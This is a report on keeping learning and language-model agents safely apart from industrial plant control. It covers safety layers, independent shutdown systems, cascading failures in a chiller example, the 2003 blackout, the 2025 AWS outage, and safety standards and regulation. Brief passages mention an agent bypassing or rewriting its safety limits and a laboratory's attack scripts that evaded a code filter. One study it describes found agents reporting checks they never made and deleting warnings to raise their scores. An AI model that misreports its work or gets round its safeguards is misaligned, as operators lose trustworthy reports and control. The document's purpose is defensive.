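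Faulty sensors can cause errors in the layer as well as in the agent. If the tank's level sensor sticks at 60%, the layer will keep allowing commands to fill the tank. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that signals keep arriving and that their values are plausible, but a reading stuck at 60% could pass both checks. The F-16 system does not start a recovery if equipment it relies on has failed, because a false reading could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull toward the ground. This prevents a harmful intervention but leaves the pilot without protection.

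A wrong twin is as serious, and Rosenthal's results do not address it, because the gate used an exact copy of the simulated column. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, measured the effect on a small simulated power grid. The gate there calculates how each command would change the flow on every line and refuses any that would overload one or cut off part of the network. In 500 trials with a simulated attacker, random software stood in for a language model and produced 421 unsafe commands. A check of the commands' format released all 421. The gate released none while its model was exact, but errors in its data changed that:

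| Error in the gate's data | Share of unsafe commands released |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Measured loads wrong by up to 20% | 5.6% |
| Lines can carry 5% less than the model assumes | 10.2% |
| Lines can carry 20% less than the model assumes | 30.1% |

Random errors in the loads partly canceled out, but the error in line capacity always made commands look safer than they were. An owner can assume lower capacities than the equipment list gives, although the gate will then refuse some safe commands. The gate also checked commands one at a time and did not model voltages.

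None of these limits help if the agent can change or bypass them. Rafy's guarantee holds only if every command passes through the gate and the equipment acts on nothing else. A forgotten vendor account breaks the first condition, and an agent that can load new controller code may break both. The agent should therefore have no account on the computer that runs the safety layer, and an engineer should approve every change to its limits. Owners can also test their safety layer by attacking it before they rely on it. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* cites a physics laboratory that ran 1,932 attack scripts against a filter for code written by a language model and found ways to evade one of the filter's stages. The mirror-coating layer has not been tested this way.

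An effective filter can also hide a bad agent's faults. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026) points out that a filtered controller may have a clean record only because the filter keeps correcting it. The paper recommends reporting violations both before and after the filter, and testing the agent with the filter off. An owner should run that test only in simulation. On the plant, the log of refused commands provides similar information. If refusals rise from one a week to ten a day, the agent, the sensors or the plant has changed, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

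### Why the safety instrumented system must share nothing with the agent

A safety layer normally uses the same ordinary plant sensors, network and controllers as the agent, and it may depend on the same model of the process. It reduces the number of bad commands, but it cannot be the last protection in a plant where a bad command could kill someone. The last protection is the safety instrumented system, which must work even when the agent, the safety layer and the data they share are all wrong.

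Suppose the agent makes one dangerous error a year, the safety layer misses one in ten, and the shutdown system fails once in 100 demands. If those failures are independent, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose the shutdown system uses the agent's pressure sensor, and that sensor causes 5% of the layer's misses. In those cases the shutdown system fails too, so the accident rate becomes

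$$1 \times \frac{1}{10} \times \left(0.05 + 0.95 \times \frac{1}{100}\right) \approx 0.006\ \text{per year}$$

or about once in 170 years. One shared sensor has removed more than four-fifths of the protection, and a better agent or a cleverer gate would not restore the independence.

Every other shared part creates the same risk. If the agent's control valve is also the shut-off valve and it jams open, neither the agent nor the shutdown system can stop the flow. If one computer runs both the gate and the shutdown logic, a single crash or intruder can stop both. A shared password lets anyone who takes over the agent disable the shutdown system, and a shared digital twin could give both the same wrong limit. Safety standards address how much independence a plant needs, but an owner can begin by listing every sensor, valve, computer, network connection and account that the two systems share.

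The agent may still need to know how close the process is to a shutdown, so the owner can send it a copy of the shutdown system's readings through a data diode. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) likewise places the safety system in the physical plant, outside the software in which the agents plan and simulate. If the agents find no acceptable plan in time, the safety system runs its own fail-safe procedure.

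## How failures spread when agent outputs feed other systems

A safety layer checks commands, but many of an agent's outputs are information, such as load forecasts, rankings of worn pumps and logbook entries. Other programs read these outputs from a database and issue commands based on them. Each command can pass every check while the commands together cause problems for the plant as a whole.

### Cascades, common causes and feedback loops

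In a cascading failure, one part's fault causes the next part to fail. For example, if one of two chillers trips, the other overheats under the full load and trips too. In a common-cause failure, a single fault disables several parts at once, as when a power cut stops both chillers. Spare capacity in the second chiller can prevent the cascade, but it can't keep either chiller running through a power cut. The pressure sensor in the previous section, which the agent shared with the shutdown system, is another possible common cause.

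In a feedback loop, a component's output returns to it as input. Ordinary control loops use this feedback to shrink errors, but a harmful loop adds the old error to the new one.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives names to these patterns in groups of language-model agents. A cascading reliability failure occurs when errors pass from agent to agent. In a "monoculture collapse", agents built on similar models all fail on the same input, which is a common-cause failure. In "conformity bias", agents reinforce each other's errors instead of checking them, which creates a feedback loop. Reid and colleagues warn that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together.

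### Tight coupling and interactive complexity

The sociologist Charles Perrow described two properties that make such failures likely in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects the next, with little slack and no time to pause or improvise. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. A system can have just one of these properties. Dams are tightly coupled but easy to understand, and universities are complex but have enough slack that a mistake in one department does not need to be fixed immediately.

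Perrow argued that systems with both properties would have serious accidents however careful their staff were, and that extra safety devices could increase the risk by adding interactions. Researchers at Berkeley disagreed after studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control centers that ran for years with very few accidents. The dispute is hard to settle because both views are compatible with a long safe record and with a rare disaster.

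An office chiller plant is loosely coupled because the building takes hours to warm up if the plant fails. Feeding an agent's output to other programs tightens the coupling by removing the delay while a person reads a forecast and phones the maintenance department. It also adds connections that the plant's drawings don't show.

### How a forecast stopped being advice

Imagine a building with offices, a clinic, and three chillers that can each supply 400 tons of cooling. Every evening, an agent forecasts the next day's peak load and shows it to the operator. The agent has no permission to change anything.

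One evening the weather feed stops updating, and the agent works from the previous day's mild weather. The operator's screen shows a predicted peak of 600 tons, a likely range of 480 to 920, a warning that the weather data is old, and the words "advisory only". The real peak will be 900 tons.

The database that stores the forecast has a single field for it, which holds a number. It keeps "600" and drops the range, the warning and the advisory label. Three other programs then read that number:

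| Program | What it does with 600 tons | What happens at 900 tons |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance schedule | Releases the third chiller for cleaning, since two can supply 800 tons | The third chiller is in pieces until evening |
| Power purchase | Buys 360 kW for the chillers, at 0.6 kW per ton | Two chillers at full load need 480 kW, and the owner buys the rest at the afternoon price |
| Setpoint optimizer | Chooses chilled water at 46 °F, which suits a light load | The water is too warm to dry the clinic's air properly |

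Each of these decisions would be sensible on a 600-ton day. A safety layer that permits 40 to 52 °F would accept the setpoint, and the technician who opens the third chiller has a valid work order. The operator may have noticed the warning and ignored the forecast, but this made no difference because the forecast was still in the database.

So far this is a common-cause failure, because three programs used the same bad number. The cascade starts in the afternoon, when two chillers run at full capacity, the condenser water warms, and high refrigerant pressure trips one of them. The other can supply only 400 tons of a 900-ton load. A feedback loop starts that night, when the agent updates its forecast from the record of cooling delivered. The plant never delivered more than 800 tons, so the record understates what the building needed, and the next forecast is likely to be too low as well.

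The agent stopped being advisory when somebody connected the optimizer to the database, because the agent's forecasts could then change the setpoint without the operator. This may have happened years after the owner approved the agent, and the agent itself did not change. To find out an agent's actual role, an owner has to trace its output to every program that reads it, and then trace the output of those programs. Much of what the owner finds will be control-adjacent automation.

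A failure may also spread outside the company. If the electricity supplier's agent uses the purchase order to plan its generation, the building's owner cannot inspect or stop that agent. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that failures between organizations' agents may be beyond the reach of any single organization's controls.

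### How errors grow along a chain and around a loop

If each stage of a chain multiplies the error it receives by $g$, an initial error $e$ becomes $g^n e$ after $n$ stages. With $g = 1.3$ and four stages,

$$1.3^4 \approx 2.9$$

so a forecast that is 50 tons too low ends up causing an error of about 143 tons. A stage can enlarge an error by extrapolating from it, for instance when a purchasing program projects one day's drop in load into a trend. If each stage instead removes a fifth of the error, $g$ is 0.8 and only about 20 tons remain after four stages.

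In a loop, the error returns and adds to the next one. If a fresh error $e$ enters in every round and a fraction $g$ of the accumulated error comes back, the total approaches

$$e\,(1 + g + g^2 + \dots) = \frac{e}{1-g}$$

With a gain of 0.8, the error settles at five times its original size. Suppose the faulty weather feed alone makes each forecast 30 tons too low, and 80% of the previous day's error returns through the cooling record. The error is 30 tons on the first day, 54 on the second and 73 on the third, and it eventually settles at 150. At a gain of exactly 1, the error grows by 30 tons every day. Above 1, each day's increase is larger than the last, until a chiller reaches full capacity or the tenants complain.

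The final error grows faster as the loop's gain approaches 1. Raising the gain from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the final error, from five times the original error to ten. Few owners know the gain of their loops, but they can estimate it on a copy of the software by adding 10 tons to a forecast and measuring how much of that increase comes back in the next day's forecast.

### The blackout of August 2003

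Investigators have documented two large cascades step by step. In both, software acted on wrong or outdated information, though neither involved a learning agent.

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario lost power. The final report of the US–Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) traces the blackout to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid and a regional organization, MISO, monitored it.

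MISO relied on a state estimator, a program that combines measurements into a model of the whole grid. Shortly after noon, the estimator's results stopped matching the measurements because it had the wrong status for a line that was out of service. An analyst turned off the automatic runs, corrected the line's status and forgot to turn the runs back on. Staff discovered this at about 14:40, but by then a second line was out and the model had the wrong status for that line too. The estimator returned to full automatic operation at 16:04.

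FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled at 14:14 without any indication that it had failed. Operators saw no alarms and assumed that nothing was wrong. At 14:32, a neighboring utility phoned about a line that had briefly tripped, but FirstEnergy had no alarm for it. When the server running the alarm software failed at 14:41, its programs moved automatically to a backup server. The alarm program was still stalled after the move, and the backup failed 13 minutes later.

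Between 15:05 and 15:42, three high-voltage lines sagged into trees and shut off, although each was carrying less than its rated load. Poor tree trimming was a cause of all three failures. The power they had carried moved to other lines and overloaded them, which caused the cascade. At 16:05:57 another major line, Sammis–Star, shut off without touching anything, because its protective relay registered the high current and low voltage as a short circuit. Most of the remaining collapse took about seven minutes.

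The investigators concluded that cutting off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, which eventually cut off 61,800 megawatts. Nobody made the smaller cut, partly because the people who could have ordered it did not know how bad the grid's condition was.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies. It reported that an outage began late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, in the system that maintains the network addresses of its DynamoDB database service in northern Virginia.

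One program writes plans for the database's address record, and three copies of a second program apply them independently. One copy fell far behind. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it applied the plan, a newer one was in place, and it overwrote that with its old one. Another copy, which was clearing out obsolete plans, then deleted the old plan. This left the address record empty, so software could not find the database. The automation could not repair the record, and engineers restored it by hand in less than three hours.

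Other services took much longer to recover. The system that manages AWS's physical servers keeps a lease on each one and uses the database to check them. Leases expired during the outage, and when the database returned, the system tried to renew so many at once that the renewals timed out. Engineers had to restrict incoming work and restart machines. Later, automatic health checks tested new machines before their network settings had arrived, so they repeatedly removed working equipment from service and put it back. Engineers switched off the automatic removal to recover capacity. Customers could not start new virtual machines normally until about 14 hours after the outage began.

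In Ohio and Virginia, as in the chiller example, programs acted on a record that no longer matched the system, and automatic protection then spread the trouble. Information can fail in the same way at a plant with a learning agent, though the effects would develop more slowly, because an office takes hours to warm up while a grid can collapse in minutes. The agent's failure may also be harder to notice than the stalled alarm program's. The alarm program produced nothing, which an attentive operator might eventually have found suspicious, but an agent with a frozen input usually keeps producing plausible forecasts.

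### Experiments with language-model agents

Experiments suggest that agents, too, handle missing information better than wrong information. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a test system that sits between an agent and its tools and alters the tools' replies. Five agent configurations passed about 92% of trials in which a tool failed to run properly but only about 48% of those in which it returned faulty data.

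The same pattern appears in messages between agents. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks, such as using websites and repairing software, and deliberately lost, delayed, cut or corrupted messages. Of the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign. That share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing and close to zero when a message never arrived. A forecast passed on without its range and warning is a partial message of this kind.

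The teams' layout made a large difference. In one layout, the agent making the final decision also received the evidence by a second route, and the team completed 53.0% of tasks despite the faults. Teams in the two layouts without that route completed about 3%. Switching to the layout with the second route turned 19% to 27% of failed runs into successes, while changing the language model did so for less than 5%. The comparison somewhat overstates the second route's benefit, because the researchers deliberately left that route undamaged. They also counted some runs as failures when the answer was right but the supporting evidence was missing.

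Errors in standing instructions spread especially easily. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put one outdated notice about a data source into the instructions of the first agent in a team. In five of six popular software frameworks, every agent ended up relying on it, and in the sixth an average of 89% did. The teams had only three or four members, but the reviewers among them failed to stop it. The spread also depended on which agent received the notice. In two frameworks with a central coordinator, a notice given to the coordinator reached every agent, while one given to a worker reached 10% to 16% of agents.

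A plainly worded false claim in an ordinary message usually did not reach the final result, though in one setting it did in 47% of runs. The contrast is unsurprising, since developers train agents to follow instructions. For a plant, it suggests that an outdated line in shared instructions, or perhaps in an equipment list that every agent consults, is more dangerous than one odd message.

Xie and colleagues also model the spread like an epidemic. An error should grow at first if

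$$\beta\,\rho(A) > \delta$$

where $\beta$ is the chance that one agent passes the error to another that reads its output, $\delta$ is the chance that an agent drops the error in a given round, and $\rho(A)$ is a number calculated from the map of who reads whom. For five agents that all read each other, $\rho(A)$ is 4. With the values fitted to such a team, the left side is about 1.5 and the right side 0.025, so the error spreads quickly. This is the loop gain again in another form, and it has a blind spot. In a one-way chain $\rho(A)$ is zero, so the rule predicts no growth, yet a test codeword still reached about 92% of the agents in a chain. The rule detects loops, and an owner who relied on it would miss a plain cascade.

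An error shared by all agents does more damage than an error in one agent's input. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave teams of agents questions that required information from several documents, and planted a factual error in either the shared input or one agent's input. Averaged over six team designs, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points with the shared error, depending on the model, and by about 2 to 4 points with the single-agent error. In the chiller plant, the frozen weather feed would deserve more attention than a mistake inside any one of the programs that use it.

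A chain of agents can also reduce some errors. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, had two or three language models in turn revise answers on topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Over three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272, a factor of about 0.8 at each handover. Agents corrected or weakened 54.6% of the tracked claims, made 7.3% worse, and deleted or wrongly "corrected" 15.2%. Factual accuracy fell from 78.9% to 76.9%. An agent can improve its score by deleting an uncertain warning. The topics also made errors easier to correct, because a model's training covers subjects like photosynthesis but not how much cooling a particular building needed yesterday.

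*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations. It reported that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently and 4.4-fold under a coordinator. Those factors estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures caused, not the number of wrong answers. Teams failed at tasks about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents, and did much better than single agents on some financial tasks. The 1.3 figure describes a whole team, so multiplying it again for each stage of a chain would be wrong.

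Tracing a failure to its source is difficult even with a complete log. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of failed runs, reports that in 71 of them the first error was in the agent's information about the task or the world, such as a plan or a belief about a web page. In 34 runs, a second, unrelated fault also contributed to the failure, the kind of combination Perrow described. Some agents reported checks they had never made, or passed a placeholder to a tool that then reported success.

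None of these experiments involved a physical plant, and several used small or inexpensive models. The 2026 report to the Australian government covers only language-model agents and does not claim that its framework extends to reinforcement learning. A plant's risk assessment should therefore not use these percentages. The comparisons are more likely to hold: wrong data is harder to notice than missing data, and a shared error is worse than a single one.

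Plants also differ from these teams in ways that could either limit or spread an error. A plant gets new measurements every few minutes, and by mid-morning they would contradict a bad load forecast. But the programs that receive the forecast are mostly conventional, and a scheduling program without a specific check will pass on the whole error, where a language model might flag a strange claim.

### Recording where data came from and how old it is

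The simplest fix in the chiller example is to store each forecast with its source, its range, the time of its weather data, an expiry time and whether anyone has approved it. The maintenance program can then reject any forecast based on weather data more than six hours old. It has to check the age at the moment it acts, not earlier as AWS's program did.

Labels help only if the receiving program has to act on them. Xie and colleagues tested software that traces each claim in a message to its source, blocks claims that contradict confirmed facts, and sends them back for correction. When they kept the screening but removed the blocking, only 3.1% of runs ended without the planted error, barely more than the 2.2% with no protection.

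With blocking, the strictest version succeeded in 94% of runs, many of which involved false claims disguised as company policy or security warnings. Each successful run took 218 seconds and used about 57,600 tokens (the word fragments language models process). Having agents review their own messages took 92 seconds and about 12,700 tokens, but worked in only 32% of runs. A 218-second delay would just fit within a chiller agent's five-minute step, but not within the 20 seconds available at the pressure vessel.

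In conventional plant software, storing extra information with each number takes very little computing but substantial labor, because engineers have to change every database and connection that now holds only the number. A wrong clock can also make good data look expired.

### Independent measurements

Comparing the stuck weather feed with a thermometer on the roof would have revealed the error on the first warm morning, because the thermometer works independently of the feed. A second forecast from the same weather service would have repeated the error and made it look confirmed.

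Getting more data also helped the agents in the experiments. In one group of 110 runs by Zhou and colleagues, a message containing a tool's result was lost while the agents could still request more data. The agents later received another table in 82 runs, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. Yu and colleagues found that retrieving extra evidence for one well-chosen agent raised accuracy by an average of 19 points and used 16% more tokens.

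The owner has to pay for the extra sensor and its calibration, and people have to spend time on cases where the two sources disagree. Somebody also has to decide in advance what the plant does in those cases. The cautious choice is to plan for the higher load, which sometimes means keeping a third chiller ready for a heat wave that doesn't happen.

### Rate limits and buffers

A limit on how fast a forecast may change gives people time to notice an error. Suppose the previous day's forecast was 880 tons and the limit is 60 tons a day. The false 600 then enters the database as 820, which is more than two chillers can supply, so the third one stays in service. But if a real heat wave raises the load from 600 to 900 tons, the forecast takes five days to catch up. An owner can avoid that delay by limiting only decreases, though this postpones maintenance and wastes some energy in mild weather.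 The limit also only delays the effect of an error, because if the feed stays frozen, the forecast will fall below 800 tons the next day.

A physical buffer loosens the coupling. With two chillers running, the building is 100 tons short, so a tank holding 600 ton-hours of cold water would cover a six-hour peak. If one of the chillers trips, the shortage grows to 500 tons and the tank lasts 72 minutes. A tank costs money, takes up space, and slowly warms. Operators may also not notice the bad forecast until the tank is nearly empty, so they need an alarm when it starts to drain unexpectedly.

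Waiting is an easier buffer to add. If the maintenance program holds its work order until seven in the morning, it can use a newer forecast and the roof reading before anyone opens the chiller. The drawback is that a technician will occasionally arrive and have nothing to do.

### Stopping rules that do not spread the failure

Stopping a faulty part shifts its work to other parts, so it can be less safe than it seems. The relay on the Sammis–Star line, the transfer to FirstEnergy's backup server and AWS's health checks all did roughly what their designers intended, but each moved the problem to another part of the system. In the chiller plant, the cut-out that stops the first chiller protects its compressor but leaves the second chiller with more than twice the load it can carry.

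A better rule acts earlier and gives up something minor. When both chillers pass 95% of capacity, the building management system could let the offices warm by two degrees and keep the clinic cool. This is a small-scale version of cutting off 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron. The drawback is that the offices would be less comfortable on some days when the chillers would have coped anyway.

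Programs that stop using a forecast need a fallback that does not depend on it, such as keeping all three chillers available and using the standard setpoint. They should not all request a new forecast at once, since a rush of simultaneous requests kept AWS's server management from recovering. Random delays between retries prevent this but slow the return to normal.

An owner can also cap how much equipment automatic rules may take out of service before a person has to decide. After its outage, AWS said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Such a cap may keep a faulty machine in service longer, so it cannot apply to compressor cut-outs or to a safety instrumented system, which must act whatever the consequences elsewhere. For those, the owner has to work out beforehand where the load will go when they trip and whether the equipment receiving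 it can carry it.

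## What safety standards and official guidance require

Owners mostly decide for themselves how far to separate a learning agent from the plant. As of December 2026, the main official support for both precautions was advice and voluntary standards. The European Union's AI law is binding, but whether it applies depends on the agent's purpose and what its failure could do, and very little on how directly the agent controls equipment.

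### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most specific advice is in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which ASD's ACSC, CISA and seven other agencies published on 3 December 2025. The nine are from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", because of safety concerns and because AI may respond too slowly. They don't forbid such control, and their list of established and potential uses of AI includes small pre-trained models that help a local controller balance loads or maintain a safe state. They urge caution where AI directly influences control, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Where AI changes the control logic itself, they recommend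 building in points where a safety threshold, a second sensor or a change in the plant's state triggers a requirement for a person to step in. For instance, an agent could fill the tank from the earlier example by itself until two level sensors disagreed and the software called the operator.

The advice on testing follows the staged release described earlier, from crude simulations to systems with real controllers. The agent should enter live operation only after sufficient testing elsewhere, and the agencies treat its first period live as further testing.

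The agencies prefer push-based data transfer. If data has to cross into the business network, they recommend a one-way route through a storage area that staff can audit.

They also want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. Owners should decide in advance how poor the AI's output may get before the plant switches over, and add the AI's possible failures to their existing safety procedures. Owners should also list the AI components and everything that relies on them. In the previous section's chiller example, such a list would have shown that three programs were reading an "advisory" forecast.

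The guidance is firmest about language models, which "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology (OT) because they can produce plausible but false information. The warning concerns physical safety, so it would cover changing a pressure vessel's alarm setting but usually not choosing a chilled-water setpoint for an office. A language model could still draft the alarm change for an engineer to assess.

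The agencies encourage owners to update their models regularly with new plant data, but want them to validate the models in simulation before deployment. Monthly retraining fits this advice, unlike continuous learning.

CISA and ASD's ACSC write that as an owner gains experience, safety thresholds in software can shift from fixed setpoints towards anomaly detection. An owner would do better to add anomaly detection and keep the fixed limits. A detector may catch faults that a fixed limit misses, but if it is a learned model, it is as hard to verify as the agent it monitors.

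All of this is voluntary, and the agencies state that their document imposes no requirements. A customer or insurer could still write parts of it into a contract.

### Learned components in functional-safety standards

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on equipment responding correctly, for example a shut-off valve closing when pressure gets too high. The International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety equipment is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 applies its principles to the process industries. Both are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract requires them.

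IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL). A SIL 1 function that acts only rarely must fail in fewer than one in 10 demands, a SIL 2 function in fewer than one in 100, and so on up to one in 10,000 for SIL 4. The 2010 edition contains little about AI. For SIL 2 and above, its software tables recommend against using AI to correct faults and against software that reconfigures itself during operation. Designers who use either technique have to justify it.

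That edition is still current. The IEC (2026) closed voting on a third edition on 13 November 2026 but had not yet published it. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The IEC issued a new complete set of IEC 61511 in June 2026.

The third edition will deal with AI by sorting software into classes. The idea comes from ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report also known as TR 5469:

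- Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards.
- Class II technology does not fully fit those standards, but engineers can identify additional methods that make up the difference.
- For Class III technology, nobody has identified a sufficient set of methods.

A small decision tree that an engineer can read line by line might be in Class I. A large neural network is more likely to be in Class II or III, depending on its task. In the draft scope published in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, Part 1 of the new edition covers Class I software, and covers Class II software only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft scope doesn't list Class III software, although engineers may still apply integrity levels to the hardware that runs it.

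TS 22440 is meant to turn the report's guidance into requirements, but it was also unfinished when last listed. The German standards body DIN still listed Part 1, which contains the requirements, as a project in May 2026. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on Part 3, which contains worked examples, in April and had not published it by June. The new edition of IEC 61508 will therefore refer the designers of many learned components to a document that may not yet be published.

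### What the standards mean by independence

The uses of AI that ISO/IEC TR 5469 considers include putting a learned model inside a safety function and letting AI control equipment while a safety function without AI protects it. TR 5469 separates cases where the AI can still affect the safety function indirectly from cases where segregation and limits on the AI's behavior prevent any effect. An owner who can show that the agent cannot affect the safety function has much less to prove about the agent.

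IEC 61511 requires process plants to keep the ordinary control system separate enough that it cannot compromise the safety instrumented system. The two systems may share a device whose failure could both cause a dangerous situation and disable the protection, such as the pressure sensor in the earlier example, only if an analysis shows that the remaining risk is acceptable. The rule applies whether or not the controller is learned.

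An agent that runs on separate equipment can still change how often the plant needs its shutdown system. Suppose conventional control pushes a vessel to its trip setting once in 10 years, and the shutdown system fails once in 100 demands. An accident then occurs about once in 1,000 years. If an agent takes the vessel to the trip setting twice a year, the accident rate rises to $2 \times 0.01 = 0.02$ a year, or once in 50 years, even though the shutdown system is unchanged. IEC 61508 also places a safety function that acts more than once a year in a different category, with a limit expressed in dangerous failures per hour. An owner who installs an agent therefore needs to redo the hazard analysis, even if the agent and the shutdown system share no equipment.

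The third edition also adds requirements on common-cause failures in Part 2, according to the IEC. Part 1 gets new requirements on levels of independence, but these concern safety assurance activities, such as how independent an assessor must be from the designers, rather than the independence of equipment.

### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The obligations for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as lifts and gas appliances, the date is now 2 August 2028.

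Chemical works and refineries are not on the list, so a European plant like the one at Yokkaichi would fall outside this category. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, the government must also have designated the organization using the AI as a "critical entity". The same software could therefore be high-risk at a designated waterworks but not at a smaller, undesignated one.

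The meaning of "safety component" narrows the category further. The European Union describes these components in the Act's introductory text as directly protecting infrastructure or people but not being necessary for the system to function. By that description, an agent that runs a waterworks' pumps is not a safety component, because the waterworks can't function without something to run them. An AI pressure monitor that controls no equipment is a safety component. An agent that supervises the monitor could also count, because the draft guidelines include control or supervision of another system that performs a safety function. Some monitoring and supervisory systems would therefore face stricter rules than an agent that controls the pumps directly.

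The 2026 amendment gives more weight to an AI system's purpose. AI used solely for performance optimization, efficiency, automation or convenience, without any safety aspect, is not a safety component. The amendment kept an exception for AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, which is a safety component whatever its purpose. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn more efficiently. Even if its maker describes it as an energy saver, it is a safety component because a failure could lead to carbon monoxide exposure, fire or an explosion.

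The European Commission has interpreted the failure test more leniently for infrastructure. Its *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of an AI system that forecasts imbalances on the electricity grid, for instance at 15-minute intervals. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead market players and affect grid stability, but it does not classify the system as high-risk because it sees no direct link to harm. That reasoning fits badly with the chiller example, in which a wrong forecast did damage because other programs acted on it. The Commission could change the example, since its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

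The provider of a high-risk agent must design it so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The Act allows a system to keep learning in use, and changes that the provider described in the first conformity assessment do not require a new one. The provider might, for example, specify which parameters may change, by how much, and which tests each version must pass. The provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs return as inputs, a feedback loop like the one in the chiller's cooling records.

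Systems already in use before the new date are exempt from most obligations until their design changes significantly, but public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) adds that further units of the same type and model are also exempt if the design stays the same. An agent that gets new weights every month would lose the exemption if retraining counts as a significant design change.

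The EU now regulates AI in industrial machinery separately. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### Learned and learning systems in aviation

Aviation regulators address learning in use more directly. A guiding principle of the roadmap that the FAA (2024) released in August 2024 is to distinguish learned AI, which is frozen in use, from learning AI, which keeps adapting. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the FAA warns that adaptation may degrade performance and weaken a system's initial safety. The FAA holds the designer and developer responsible for meeting requirements. The roadmap's section on certifying aircraft concerns learned AI.

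The concept paper on machine learning from EASA, Europe's aviation regulator, covers models that developers train offline and freeze before approval. What it permits also depends on how much authority the AI has. Level 1 AI assists a person, and Level 2 AI works with a person as part of a team. The paper leaves Level 3, which covers more autonomous systems, for later.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, linked to the AI Act's requirements. They also cover Levels 1 and 2, and EASA plans a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular parts of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). In a 2026 paper, EASA lists configuration control, robustness testing and performance monitoring among the evidence that developers need. Configuration control means knowing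 exactly which approved version is installed. A checksum can establish that for a frozen model, but a continuously learning model would stop matching the approved version after its first update.

The aviation approach is harder to afford in a plant. A manufacturer can spread the cost of approving one frozen model over hundreds of identical aircraft, but an agent fitted to one chiller plant may be useful only there. Unlike an aircraft model, that agent may also need retraining when the building's use changes, for example when a tenant turns offices into a clinic.

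### Nuclear power

In September 2024, the nuclear regulators of the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, which sets out principles rather than requirements. The regulators advise developers to consider the consequences of an AI failure together with how autonomously the system acts. For example, an AI tool that sorts maintenance records would need less scrutiny than one that adjusts reactor equipment. The regulators also advise developers to manage the system throughout its life, including after it enters service.

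Existing nuclear law is a bigger obstacle to controllers that keep learning in use. Under 10 CFR 50.59, a long-standing American rule, a reactor's owner must evaluate changes to the plant as described in its safety analysis, and must get the regulator's approval first if a change could, for instance, make an accident more than minimally more likely. That process would be difficult to apply to a controller that updated itself every night, and much easier to apply to a frozen model with occasional, documented updates.

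| Who | Binding? | Learning in use | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, ASD's ACSC and partners | No | Update models, but validate them in simulation first | Limit active control without a person in the loop; no safety decisions by language models |
| IEC 61508 and 61511 | Only where law, a regulator or a contract requires them | 2010 edition recommends against self-reconfiguring software at SIL 2 and above | Ordinary control must not compromise the safety system |
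| EU AI Act | Yes; from 2 December 2027 for infrastructure | Permitted; changes planned in the first assessment need no new one | People must be able to override and stop high-risk AI |
| EASA | Guidance and proposals | Guidance covers models frozen at approval | Assistance and teamwork first |
| FAA | Roadmap not binding | Treats learned and learning AI separately | Designer and developer remain responsible |
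| US, UK and Canadian nuclear regulators | Joint paper not binding; plant licenses are | Manage the system throughout its life | More scrutiny as autonomy and consequences increase |

### The undefined "human in the loop"

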